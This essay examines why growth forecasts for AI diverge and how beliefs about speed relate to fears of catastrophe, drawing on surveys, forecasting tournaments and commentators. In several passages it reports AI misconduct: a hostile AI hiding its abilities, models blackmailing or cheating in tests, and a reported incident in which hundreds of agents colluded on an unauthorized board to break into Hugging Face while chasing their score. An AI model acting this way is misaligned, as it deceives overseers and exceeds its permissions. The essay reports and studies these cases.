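The dates cause a larger problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030. AI could reach the rapid level months after that period ends, so a forecast of 3.3 percent may reveal little about what such AI would do. The forecasts for 2045–2049 avoid this problem, but the scenarios don't describe AI after 2030. Someone who expects AI to stall then and someone who expects another 15 years of rapid improvement could choose the same scenario and forecast very different growth, which the method would count as disagreement about the economy.

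Respondents may also have pictured different AI in 2030. Karger and colleagues read their written explanations and found that those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They argue that such a consistent pattern can't explain much of the disagreement. This is a fair defence of the comparison among economists, but not of the comparison between economists and insiders. If many economists left out the robots, their low forecasts are based on a weaker AI than the one insiders have in mind.

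The information shown with the questions could also have influenced respondents' answers. The growth question included a chart of past growth, which Karger and colleagues admit may have pulled answers towards the historical average. The AI question included the results of an earlier expert panel, which had given the three scenarios probabilities of about 30, 48 and 22 percent. Seeing those numbers may have drawn respondents' own probabilities closer together and made disagreement about AI look smaller than it was.

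Who answered also matters. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and got usable answers from 121, including only two from their list of well-known economists. They weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to match the people they had invited. Without the weights, the economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s after rapid progress is 4.0 percent instead of 3.5. Only 27 of the 52 AI experts work in industry, and the rest are policy researchers. Cunningham's insiders expect AI to add at least 3 points to growth, while the median AI expert in the survey expects an overall growth rate of 2.5 percent up to 2030. The two studies evidently cover different people, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the insiders with the most extreme views. Still, a quarter of their AI experts expected growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s if progress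 was rapid.

A second survey supports the main result. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which polls a larger group of experts every month, asked a shorter version of the same questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in the first survey, but still forecast growth of 2.5 percent up to 2030. The panel's computer scientists gave rapid progress only a 15 percent chance, but expected it to bring growth of 5 percent, compared with the economists' 3 percent. Their greater optimism about growth therefore doesn't come from thinking rapid AI progress is more likely.

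In the first survey, economists who gave rapid AI progress above-average odds expected growth of 3.3 percent up to 2030 if it happened, slightly below the 3.5 percent their colleagues expected. For the late 2040s, they expected 4.0 percent and their colleagues 3.3 percent. Economists who are more optimistic about AI progress may also expect it to raise growth more over longer periods, but with about 30 people in each group, the difference could be chance.

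### Three assumptions behind the gap

Growth forecasts differ over whether AI can make discoveries, as well as over AI itself and the economy. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Anton Shenk attributes forecasts ranging from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year to three assumptions and suggests evidence that would test each.

| Question | Low forecasts assume | High forecasts assume | Evidence for the high forecasts |
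|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks can AI do? | Only those with a clear measure of success | Harder tasks too, as models improve | Wage gaps between occupations narrow as AI spreads |
| Can institutions absorb it? | Regulation, licensing and liability keep adoption slow | Profits pay for overcoming the obstacles | Use deepens in regulated sectors such as health care |
| Can it automate invention? | AI gives a one-off gain, then growth returns to trend | Research grows with computing power, not with the number of scientists | Research output rises with spending on computing |

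Shenk illustrates the first question with Acemoglu and Korinek. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough, where success depends on context and may not be obvious for a long time. Korinek thinks difficulty varies continuously and that AI will manage progressively harder tasks. Korinek forecasts growth of 18 percent a year and Acemoglu a productivity gain of 0.71 percent over ten years, so their annual figures differ more than 200-fold. Shenk puts the gap at 25-fold because he compares Korinek's annual figure with Acemoglu's ten-year total. Both men are economists, so economists too can evidently disagree about what AI will be able to do.

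Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 points to annual productivity growth, while the OECD's models give barely 0.5. Both accept that AI does useful work, but they differ over how quickly firms will adopt it and regulators will allow it. Karger and colleagues found this kind of dispute to be most common among economists.

The third question is about both AI and the economy, so it falls on both sides of Cunningham's distinction. The answer depends on whether AI can design good experiments and whether more experiments would raise growth. Even if AI could do all research, an economist who thinks new ideas are rapidly getting harder to find might still forecast 3 percent growth.

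*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) makes the boundary harder to draw by arguing that AI can be competent at individual tasks and still be unable to replace a team. People have different strengths and can make up for one another's weaknesses, whereas copies of one model share the same gaps, so a human team can outperform AI that is more competent than any person on the team. A survey respondent who expects AI to be very capable but bad at teamwork could therefore consider rapid AI progress likely and still forecast little growth. Karger and colleagues would count that as a view about the economy, though Cunningham could reasonably call it a view about AI.

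*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce everything else. Gains in narrow capabilities can speed up further gains without a similar acceleration in broad capabilities or output. An insider who sees AI speed up work in a laboratory and an economist who sees it perform poorly in a hospital could therefore both be right about the pace of progress.

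### Which speed divides whom

The economists in these surveys disagree mainly about how fast capable AI would raise output, and much of that depends on how quickly it spreads through the economy. They also disagree about how fast AI capabilities will improve, but most think this would affect growth so little that their forecasts hardly reflect it. Acemoglu is an exception, because his forecast depends on AI staying limited.

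AI insiders and economists disagree about both AI itself and how the economy would respond to it. Insiders who forecast 20 or 30 percentage points of extra growth must expect AI to do nearly all work soon, including physical work and research, and few economists consider that likely. Cunningham is probably right on that point. But economists wouldn't forecast similar growth even if they expected the same AI. Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated explosive growth on the assumption that AI could do most or all human tasks, and Clancy still thought such growth unlikely.

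The difference matters for judging risk because an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5 percent hasn't necessarily forecast slow AI progress. The typical economist in the survey forecast that growth rate while giving AI at least a one in ten chance of surpassing the best human minds by 2030. Economists who disagree about growth can also share a concern about AI. Brynjolfsson has said that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzle him, but Fortune (2026) reported in July that both had signed a statement calling for urgent action on AI. They were concerned about its effect on workers and society, not extinction.

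## How a belief about speed becomes a belief about catastrophe

A person needs other beliefs to get from a forecast of 20 percent annual growth to a serious chance of extinction from AI, or from a forecast of 2.5 percent to a negligible chance. Several of these beliefs are about how fast AI capabilities improve and have little to do with economic growth.

### Why speed could bring danger

People usually make a technology safe by using it, finding its faults and fixing them, which takes time. Suppose a regulator needs two years to study a fault in AI systems and bring in a rule. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 4.3 months, the recent rate in METR's data that Tadepalli used, AI will be doing tasks nearly 50 times as long when the rule takes effect. If the length doubled every two years, the tasks would be only twice as long, and neither result depends on how fast GDP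 grows.

Growth matters more for who makes the decisions. An economy can't double every three or four years while a person checks everything AI does, because checking would limit output and firms that stopped doing it would outgrow the rest. Noah Smith (2026), in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, expects economic pressure to take people out of the loop wherever data are plentiful, results are easy to verify and there are no physical obstacles. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the automation company Mechanize, described in 2023 how this could end badly even if no AI deceived anyone. In his scenario, AI and robots go from producing a tenth of GDP to nearly all of it within one to ten years, and growth speeds up at least tenfold. People retire and hold power only in name. The AIs' values then drift until they stop listening to people. Explosive growth almost requires a handover of this kind,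 though one could also happen without such growth if firms let AI make decisions that don't raise output much.

The abilities themselves could be dangerous too. AI that can do every job can do the work of a burglar or a general, and AI that can do all research can do weapons research. Smith points out that nearly every tractor and harvester in the developed world runs on software, which he expects AI to write before long. A malicious update could then stop the machines, and people would start to starve within weeks. He doesn't rank this among his worst fears, because he expects many competing AIs, and one could repair what another had broken. Defenders get the new abilities as well as attackers, so this argument holds only if attackers benefit more, or sooner.

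### Why slowness could bring safety

Expecting slow change lowers the estimated risk of catastrophe by similar steps. If change is slow, a small accident can warn people before a large one happens, and people have time to adapt. AI would also have to work through the same human bottlenecks as everyone else.

Smith argued that smaller disasters can serve as warnings in an interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate programme about AI doom (Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*). He said that anyone could have calculated how explosive fertiliser is, but American institutions acted on the danger only after Timothy McVeigh killed a couple of hundred people with it. He said his biggest fear had always been an AI that became powerful enough to destroy everyone before a smaller disaster made the danger plain.

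In AI safety, "slow" can mean something that economists would call extremely fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects a slow take-off, meaning that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that a slow take-off would let everyone see that something enormous was happening before the situation became desperate, let researchers test AIs slightly below human level, and give governments time to get involved. In a fast take-off, the methods for keeping AI under control would have to work the first time.

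But a doubling in four years is growth of 19 percent a year, which is nearly explosive. Cowen's forecast of 2.5 percent is far slower than anything Christiano has in mind. Christiano's reassurance depends on people seeing growth pick up in stages. If growth stays at 2.5 percent while AI improves in the laboratory, there is no economic warning.

### One capable system is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, raised the objection in a 2021 reply to Christiano. He expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He expected ordinary growth partly because of regulation and slow adoption. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic. An AI that could design one in an hour would therefore add little to output.

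According to Astral Codex Ten, he has also said seriously that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. The car needs government approval, while an AI could cause a catastrophe without it. An AI that planned to harm people might also hide its abilities until it could win, which would hold down economic growth in the meantime. If its IQ were 200 and doubled every six months, and it needed an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, its best plan would be to hide its abilities for a year.

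The logical point holds even if Yudkowsky is wrong about all of this. National output is the combined output of millions of firms and offices, so a few very capable users hardly affect it. If one firm in a hundred used AI to double its output and the rest ignored it, GDP would rise by about 1 percent. But the danger from misuse depends on the most capable and malicious users, however few they are.

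A reader of Eli Dourado's essay on bottlenecks drew the same conclusion in the discussion at *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*. He accepted that regulation might stifle AI's economic effects. He thought this made AI less likely to disrupt the economy before it became an existential danger, but didn't reduce the danger. If he is right, slow institutions could even increase the risk by preventing the visible economic upheaval that would have made people careful.

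Slow diffusion might still reduce the risk by limiting how many people could do harm. Suppose each person with access to a sufficiently powerful system has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with it in any year. With 100 such people, the risk is 0.1 percent a year, and with 10,000 it is nearly 10 percent. But use by individuals is the part of diffusion that has been fast, and a person with an account can misuse a system without the reorganisation of hospitals and ministries that growth requires.

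### Obstacles to destruction

The best reply is that practical obstacles also hinder people and machines trying to destroy things. Ege Erdil, another founder of Mechanize, gave a historical example on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*AGI is still 30 years away*). Before the Second World War, the British government expected bombing to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties in the first few weeks, but Britain had fewer than that in the entire war. Defenders shot down bombers that flew by day, crews that flew by night mostly missed, and firefighters put out the fires. When the Allies bombed Germany, they spent four or five dollars for each dollar of capital they destroyed.

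Patel objected that a single night of firebombing in Tokyo killed 84,000 people. Erdil answered that the raid came after years of war, and that planners had been wrong by a factor of about a hundred over the period they were planning for. Both have a point, because practical obstacles made the planners' forecast look badly wrong for years, until the bombers improved.

The obstacles that slow growth aren't all obstacles to destruction.

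| Obstacle | Effect on growth | Effect on a destructive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approvals, building permits, licences | Large | Small, unless the plan needs a supplier who obeys the law |
| Staff who resist AI and firms that reorganise slowly | Large | Small |
| Slow experiments | Large in medicine and science | Large for a new virus |
| Shortages of robots, chips and power | Large | Large for an AI that has to replace people, small for a virus or a cyberattack |

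Cowen's and Dourado's most convincing examples belong in the top two rows, where the protection is weakest. The bottom row is more reassuring about the kind of AI takeover seen in films, because to do without people, an AI would have to control mining, chip factories, data centres and robot manufacturing. Smith thinks it will need people to do physical work for years.

Weak links can protect people as well as hold back output. Suppose a plot has ten steps that must all succeed, each with a 50 percent chance. It works about once in a thousand attempts. If AI raises every step to 90 percent, the plot works 35 percent of the time. If one step stays at 50 percent, it still works 19 percent of the time, so that step offers little protection. But if one step stays at 1 percent, the chance falls to 0.4 percent. The argument from bottlenecks can therefore apply to catastrophe too, provided that at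 least one necessary step remains very hard and the plotters can't keep trying. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons that would kill nearly everyone, but never got them. Whether AI would have helped such a group past its hardest step depends on biology and engineering, and can't be inferred from national growth figures.

### Tyler Cowen's reasons

Cowen is the obvious example of someone who expects slow growth and isn't very worried about extinction. But he didn't cite slow growth when he explained his view of the risk, almost two years before he published his nine reasons for a slow take-off.

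Cowen's essay appeared on his blog in March 2023 as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, and The Free Press reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023). He wrote that for as long as most Americans can remember, they have lived in a bubble outside history, protected by their country's power and by the absence of truly radical technological change. He predicted upheaval because AI was about to bring such change. He compared AI to the printing press, which helped cause both the scientific revolution and the wars of religion, and he expected the good to outweigh the bad considerably.

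His main argument against the pessimists is that nobody can foresee the effects of such a technology. When printing and fossil fuels were new, no one had much idea what would follow. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction by AI, is pretty unlikely.

This is a good reason to distrust a detailed story about extinction, but it gives little reason to think extinction is unlikely. If there were a hundred equally likely futures and 15 of them ended in extinction, each future would have a probability of only 1 percent, but the probability of extinction would be 15 percent. Cowen would have to explain why few futures end badly, and he can't do that by being agnostic about the future. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* made a related complaint, that Cowen uses uncertainty about a technology's distant effects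 to dismiss technical arguments about its immediate ones. For example, engineers can say that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change civilisation.

Cowen also distrusts long arguments. He thinks destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to explain how a complicated future society would work, so people who keep reasoning about the far future from a blank slate talk themselves into pessimism. He has particular contempt for nine-part arguments built on eight new concepts from LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate about AI risk has taken place. The bias toward pessimism he describes seems real, and it explains why some people may be too worried, but it can't be used to work out how worried they should be.

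The rest of the essay is about what to do. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land, and answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the calm period is ending anyway. If America waits, the world may get a "more Chinese" version of the problem, and he considers international agreement hopeless when countries can't revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He also expects AI to help against other existential risks, and has funded some work on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people want. Rivalry with China is an argument against a pause even for someone who thinks the danger is high, but the rivalry doesn't make catastrophe less likely, and a race might well make it more likely.

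In May 2023 Tyler Cowen told the economist Russ Roberts that people worried about AI risk needed a more convincing case and were too ready to give up freedom and strengthen the state (Roberts (2023), in *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*). He told Baskin he has "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world".

If Cowen raised his growth forecast to 15 percent a year, his stated reasons for staying calm and opposing a pause would be at least as strong as before. The future would be even harder to predict, he would have the same reason to distrust the long arguments on LessWrong, and falling behind China would do more harm. On this evidence, his growth forecast supports very little of either position. His calm rests mainly on unpredictability and distrust of long arguments, and his opposition to a pause rests on rivalry between states and dislike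 of state power.

Beliefs about speed and catastrophe may still be indirectly connected. Cowen distrusts growth forecasts that break with the smooth historical record, and he distrusts forecasts of extinction because they depend on chains of reasoning that can't be checked against any record. Both opinions come from the same habit of mind, so among people who think as he does, expecting slow growth would correlate with low concern about catastrophe without causing it.

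### Fast growth without the doom

Tamay Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize with Barnett to automate all work. The company would profit from automation, but Besiroglu and Erdil published their case for explosive growth before founding it. They are the clearest exceptions to the idea that people who forecast very fast growth fear a catastrophe.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, and that these AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and his co-founders complain that the book offers parables instead of the evidence it needs. Yudkowsky and Soares do list cases of bad behaviour, such as models that resorted to blackmail in tests or cheated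 on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his co-founders reply that people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler, so these cases fit human motives better than alien ones.

They also reject the book's comparison with evolution. The book argues that training may not produce the motives that trainers intend, just as evolution shaped people to spread their genes but left them with a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can select only genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. In their view, training is closer to how a child learns, and a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

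Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get only one try, because there is a gap between AI too weak to kill everyone and AI strong enough to succeed. Barnett and colleagues' most important argument is that getting from one to the other will take a long time. Microsoft can resist being shut down in some circumstances but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through similar stages. People will find and fix problems along the way, as they did with cars and planes. They think OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through this kind of repeated patching, without any grand solution to alignment.

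This answers the claim that AI will become dangerous suddenly, but only partly answers the worry about speed. Erdil told Patel that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does in about 2045, and Besiroglu put it perhaps five years earlier. After that, they expect the economy to double every year. Cars became safer over many decades, but an economy that doubles every year becomes a thousand times larger in ten years, so the stage at which AIs are about as hard to control as Microsoft might be short.

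Their timelines also make them less of an exception than they seem. They expect explosive growth but slow progress towards it, which leaves some 15 or 20 years to notice problems. They reject the idea of an "intelligence explosion" much as they would reject calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Their relative calm is what we would expect if worry comes from expecting capabilities to grow fast. Their critic Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi, in *You Better Mechanize*) likewise attributes their attitude partly to the belief that human-level AI is far off. He adds that they expect the problems to be remarkably easy and accept some outcomes that he strongly objects to.

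Besiroglu and Erdil also doubt that anyone can do much about the distant future. Erdil prefers good, adaptable institutions to a detailed plan, because he expects any plan made today to be obsolete by the time it is needed. This position is close to Cowen's agnosticism, though the two men disagree with Cowen about growth by a factor of about forty.

Their confidence in repeated fixing was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity exercise broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the exercise was scored. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which an AI pursues its score at the expense of the task, as a plausible risk, and people did survive this case and could learn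 from it. But a break-in by several hundred cooperating agents is a much more serious fault than a chatbot flattering its users.

### Slow growth with plenty to fear

Daron Acemoglu is an exception on the other side. He now expects AI to raise total factor productivity by only about 0.55 percent over ten years, a little less than he estimated in 2024 (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). But he has been warning about the dangers of AI for years.

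He worries mostly about who gains and who loses. In Calcalist's *AI is bad for equality, the working class, and democracy*, he argues that automation will concentrate wealth, leave people with less meaningful work and weaken liberal democracy. None of this requires fast growth. If a firm replaces a worker who costs $50,000 a year with a system that costs $48,000, the economy saves $2,000 and the worker loses a $50,000 job. Many such replacements could do a great deal of political damage while adding little to GDP.

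In the same interview, Acemoglu lists the loss of control over AI among the dangers that almost everyone underestimates, along with the death of American democracy and international wars. He may well mean that societies will lose control over what companies do with AI, so it would be a stretch to read this as a forecast of extinction. He also told Fortune that giving in to fear is the worst kind of response (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). His views show that someone can expect little AI-driven growth and still think AI dangerous, but they are weak evidence about AI catastrophe, meaning extinction or unrecoverable collapse.

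### People who changed their minds

Smith is the most useful case because he has explained his change of mind at length. In 2023 he argued that language models wouldn't destroy the human race because they could only talk. By February 2026, AI had learned to write and run software by itself from a short instruction, and he was much more worried. He had failed to see that computer code is also a language, and an easier one to learn because a programmer can check whether it works.

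He now mainly fears that a single angry person will get around an AI's safeguards and have it design a lethal, slow-acting virus and arrange for a laboratory to make it. He calls such an AI a genie because it is very powerful and does what it is told, and he thinks it is more dangerous than a machine god with a will of its own. He is partly reassured when AI agents disobey, because a disobedient AI is less useful to a murderer and the incident serves as a warning to everyone else.

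Smith's numbers are muddled. In December 2025 he told Shapira that the chance of extinction was 0.1 percent, and he later added that he might have said 1 percent for the collapse of civilisation. He now puts the chance of either at about 10 percent. The "tenfold" rise is from the earlier 1 percent for collapse. He based the new figure partly on arguing with chatbots, whose estimate rose from 1.5 percent to 10 percent, and partly on a 2023 study in which forecasters' answers clustered near zero and near 10 percent. That is a shaky way to measure a risk, but his reasons for changing his mind don't depend on the figure.

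A higher growth forecast isn't among those reasons. Smith hadn't previously thought technology moved slowly, either. In March 2023, he called Cowen's essay very good but disagreed that radical change was only beginning, because he thought it had been going on for more than a decade (Smith, 2023). By 2026, he had learned that AI could act and that it would obey anyone who got past its safeguards. That is partly a belief about how fast AI's capabilities are advancing, but his focus had also changed. By his own account, he had spent his time on the superintelligence that Yudkowsky had told him to think about, which he still considers unlikely to kill anyone.

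Charles Jones has apparently changed his view in a similar way. According to Smith, Jones used to think the very good and very bad effects of AI would arrive at about the same time, and now expects the bad ones first. He still forecasts slow growth for decades because of weak links, which are also why he expects the harm early.

In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum describes finding Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but doing little about them. The writer then settled into a more moderate view, that AI would upset the economy and many people would lose their jobs. The attack on Hugging Face turned that view into a fear of extinction by providing evidence of how AI agents behave. The writer had already expected large economic effects for years, but neither that belief alone nor years of reading had produced the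 fear.

Borretti's *The Education of a Doomer* (2026) fits the common explanation somewhat better. He went from excited about AI to extremely concerned, and economics is the first subject on which he says he changed his mind, ahead of alignment and control. He had believed that automation was good because people had automated 99 percent of the jobs of 1790 without causing mass unemployment. But that belief is about whether workers find new jobs, and a person could give it up without expecting faster economic growth.

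Barnett's emphasis has moved the other way. In 2023 he described a scenario in which AIs drift out of human control, called it somewhat likely and very bad, and said he wasn't sure what to do about it. He still largely accepts that scenario, including the tenfold acceleration in growth. But he now thinks AIs are unlikely to seize power violently, and that a peaceful, lawful transfer of power to them would probably be good or at least neutral. He also wants AI development to go faster because of the lives it could save. He says his views have changed less than critics suppose. A new growth forecast can't explain whatever change there was, because he has predicted explosive growth throughout.

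## What forecasting studies show about speed and risk

Nobody seems to have surveyed progress economists about both their growth forecasts and their odds of an AI catastrophe. The closest studies cover AI specialists, superforecasters and people close to effective altruism. They can show whether people in those groups who expect faster change also tend to fear disaster more, but applying the results to Cowen's readers or the guests at Crawford's conference is guesswork.

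### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 32 AI specialists, took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast dozens of events up to 2100, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. The institute rewarded accuracy and persuasive explanations. It also rewarded correct predictions of the other group's answers, because that required understanding the other side's best arguments.

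One question was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25 percent, according to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). Longterm Wiki gives the two groups' odds of extinction from AI. The forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. They are odds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given date that AGI existed.

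| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| AGI by 2100 | 75% | 87% |
| A year of 15% world growth by 2100 | 2.5% | 25% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

At first sight, these forecasts are strong evidence for the speed explanation. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of very fast growth gives 15 percent for the superforecasters and 12 percent for the AI experts. We would expect similar figures if extinction happened only in worlds with very fast growth and both groups considered those worlds about equally dangerous. The difference in their growth forecasts would then explain the whole difference in their extinction forecasts.

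The 25 percent figure is the median of only five people's forecasts. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave a median of 5 percent on the same growth question, compared with 3 percent for the superforecasters. Using 5 percent instead of 25 raises the AI experts' ratio from 12 to 60 percent, and growth forecasts then explain very little. The follow-up didn't reward accuracy and the answers were hurried, but with 23 respondents it probably still represents the group better than the five more careful forecasts do.

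The superforecasters thought AGI was likely by 2100 but very fast growth was extremely unlikely, so their low growth forecast didn't come from doubts about AI. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues similarly expected modest growth even after rapid AI progress. But the AI experts gave AGI by 2050 more than twice the odds that the superforecasters did, so the tournament can't show whether fear of AI is linked to expecting fast growth or to expecting fast progress in AI capabilities.

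The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the institute, reports a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants.

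Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI also made unusually extreme forecasts, but only about the distant future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. A more charitable explanation is that small differences compound. If one person expects growth of 2 percent a year and another expects 4 percent, their estimates of the economy's size differ by only 2 percent for next year, but by a factor of about 4.5 for 2100.

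### Two months of argument

Participants in the tournament had dozens of questions to answer, so they may not have debated AI thoroughly. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven "concerned" participants were all specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the study, and by other effective altruists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

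The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted if it kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Six concerned participants lowered their odds, but three of them attributed this to the attention politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

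Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90 percent and the concerned group at 88 percent. These similar figures suggest that the sceptics' calm did not come from expecting AI to stay weak all century.

They disagreed widely about what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics therefore expected people to stay in charge for centuries after AI could outthink them at nearly everything. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the reason for this long delay as an open question. Some sceptics said AI would also need strong physical abilities,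 or a "long tail" of tasks would still need humans. Jones expects slow growth because of the same "long tail". This is the study's best support for the idea that people discount the danger because they expect slow change.

One can roughly estimate how much the dates could explain by assuming that a catastrophe can happen only after AI has displaced humans, and that displacement has the same chance of happening each year until it does.

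| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of displacement | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of displacement by 2100 | 91% | 12% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of catastrophe if displacement comes by 2100 | 22% | 1% |

The concerned group's odds of catastrophe are 167 times the sceptics'. Timing accounts for a factor of about 8, and the remaining factor of about 21 reflects different views of what AI would do once it had that much power. This breakdown depends heavily on assuming the same chance of displacement each year. If the sceptics put the chance of displacement by 2100 at only about half a percent, timing would explain the whole difference. They may have thought so, although that is a very low figure for people who expected AI to outperform humans at almost all mental work by then.

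Rosenberg and colleagues also identified reasons for the disagreement besides timing. The groups differed on when AI would far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Speed affects society's response, because people need time to organise one, but has little to do with what goals an AI develops.

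The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or push average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group put most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly. These outcomes are much broader than existential catastrophe, so the dispute may not be only about timing. If the sceptics' 30 percent were spread evenly over the period, about 2.7 percent would fall before 2100, over 20 times their odds of existential catastrophe by then. They must have expected most AI disasters to be survivable, to come late, or both.

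### Looking for a crux by 2030

The 22 participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would take such a finding seriously. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, on average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

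Even a good crux left people far apart, with neither side moving close to where the other began. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question, in which a concerned participant puts the risk at 25 percent and gives some event a one in five chance. The participant's estimate falls to 6 percent if the event happens and rises to 30 percent if it doesn't. A sceptic with an equally informative question might start at 1 percent and move to 3.4 or 0.4 percent.

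The near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes. This counts against the idea that growth forecasts drive fear of AI, at least for growth up to 2030, but it is weaker evidence about growth in 2060. A question can be a poor crux because the answer wouldn't matter to anyone, or because everyone already expects the same answer. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until everyone suddenly dies, so someone who agrees with him would also learn almost nothing from five years of ordinary growth.

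The two groups mostly favoured different questions. The concerned participants wanted to know about alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Neither group put growth near the top of its list, which would be odd if growth were the main source of their disagreement.

### Weak arguments and starting beliefs

Matt Clancy thinks these attempts to persuade failed because the arguments on both sides are weak, so nobody should change their mind much on hearing them. For example, readers of Jones and Tonetti's simulations have to decide which assumptions to believe before they can get a forecast from the model. Clancy thinks people base such decisions on a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. (The Asterisk essay that makes this argument appeared under the magazine's name, but its author writes as a sceptic who took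 part in the 2023 debate on explosive growth, which only fits Clancy.)

He admits that this is partly true by definition, since one could call any argument that persuades nobody weak. But it helps explain how people can understand each other and still not converge. Suppose two people agree that a piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then doubles the odds each of them gives. A person who started at 2.5 percent moves to 4.9, and a person who started at 25 moves to 40. They agree about the evidence, yet the gap between them grows from 22.5 percentage points to about 35. To bring the first person up to 25 percent, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely if explosive growth were coming as if it weren't.

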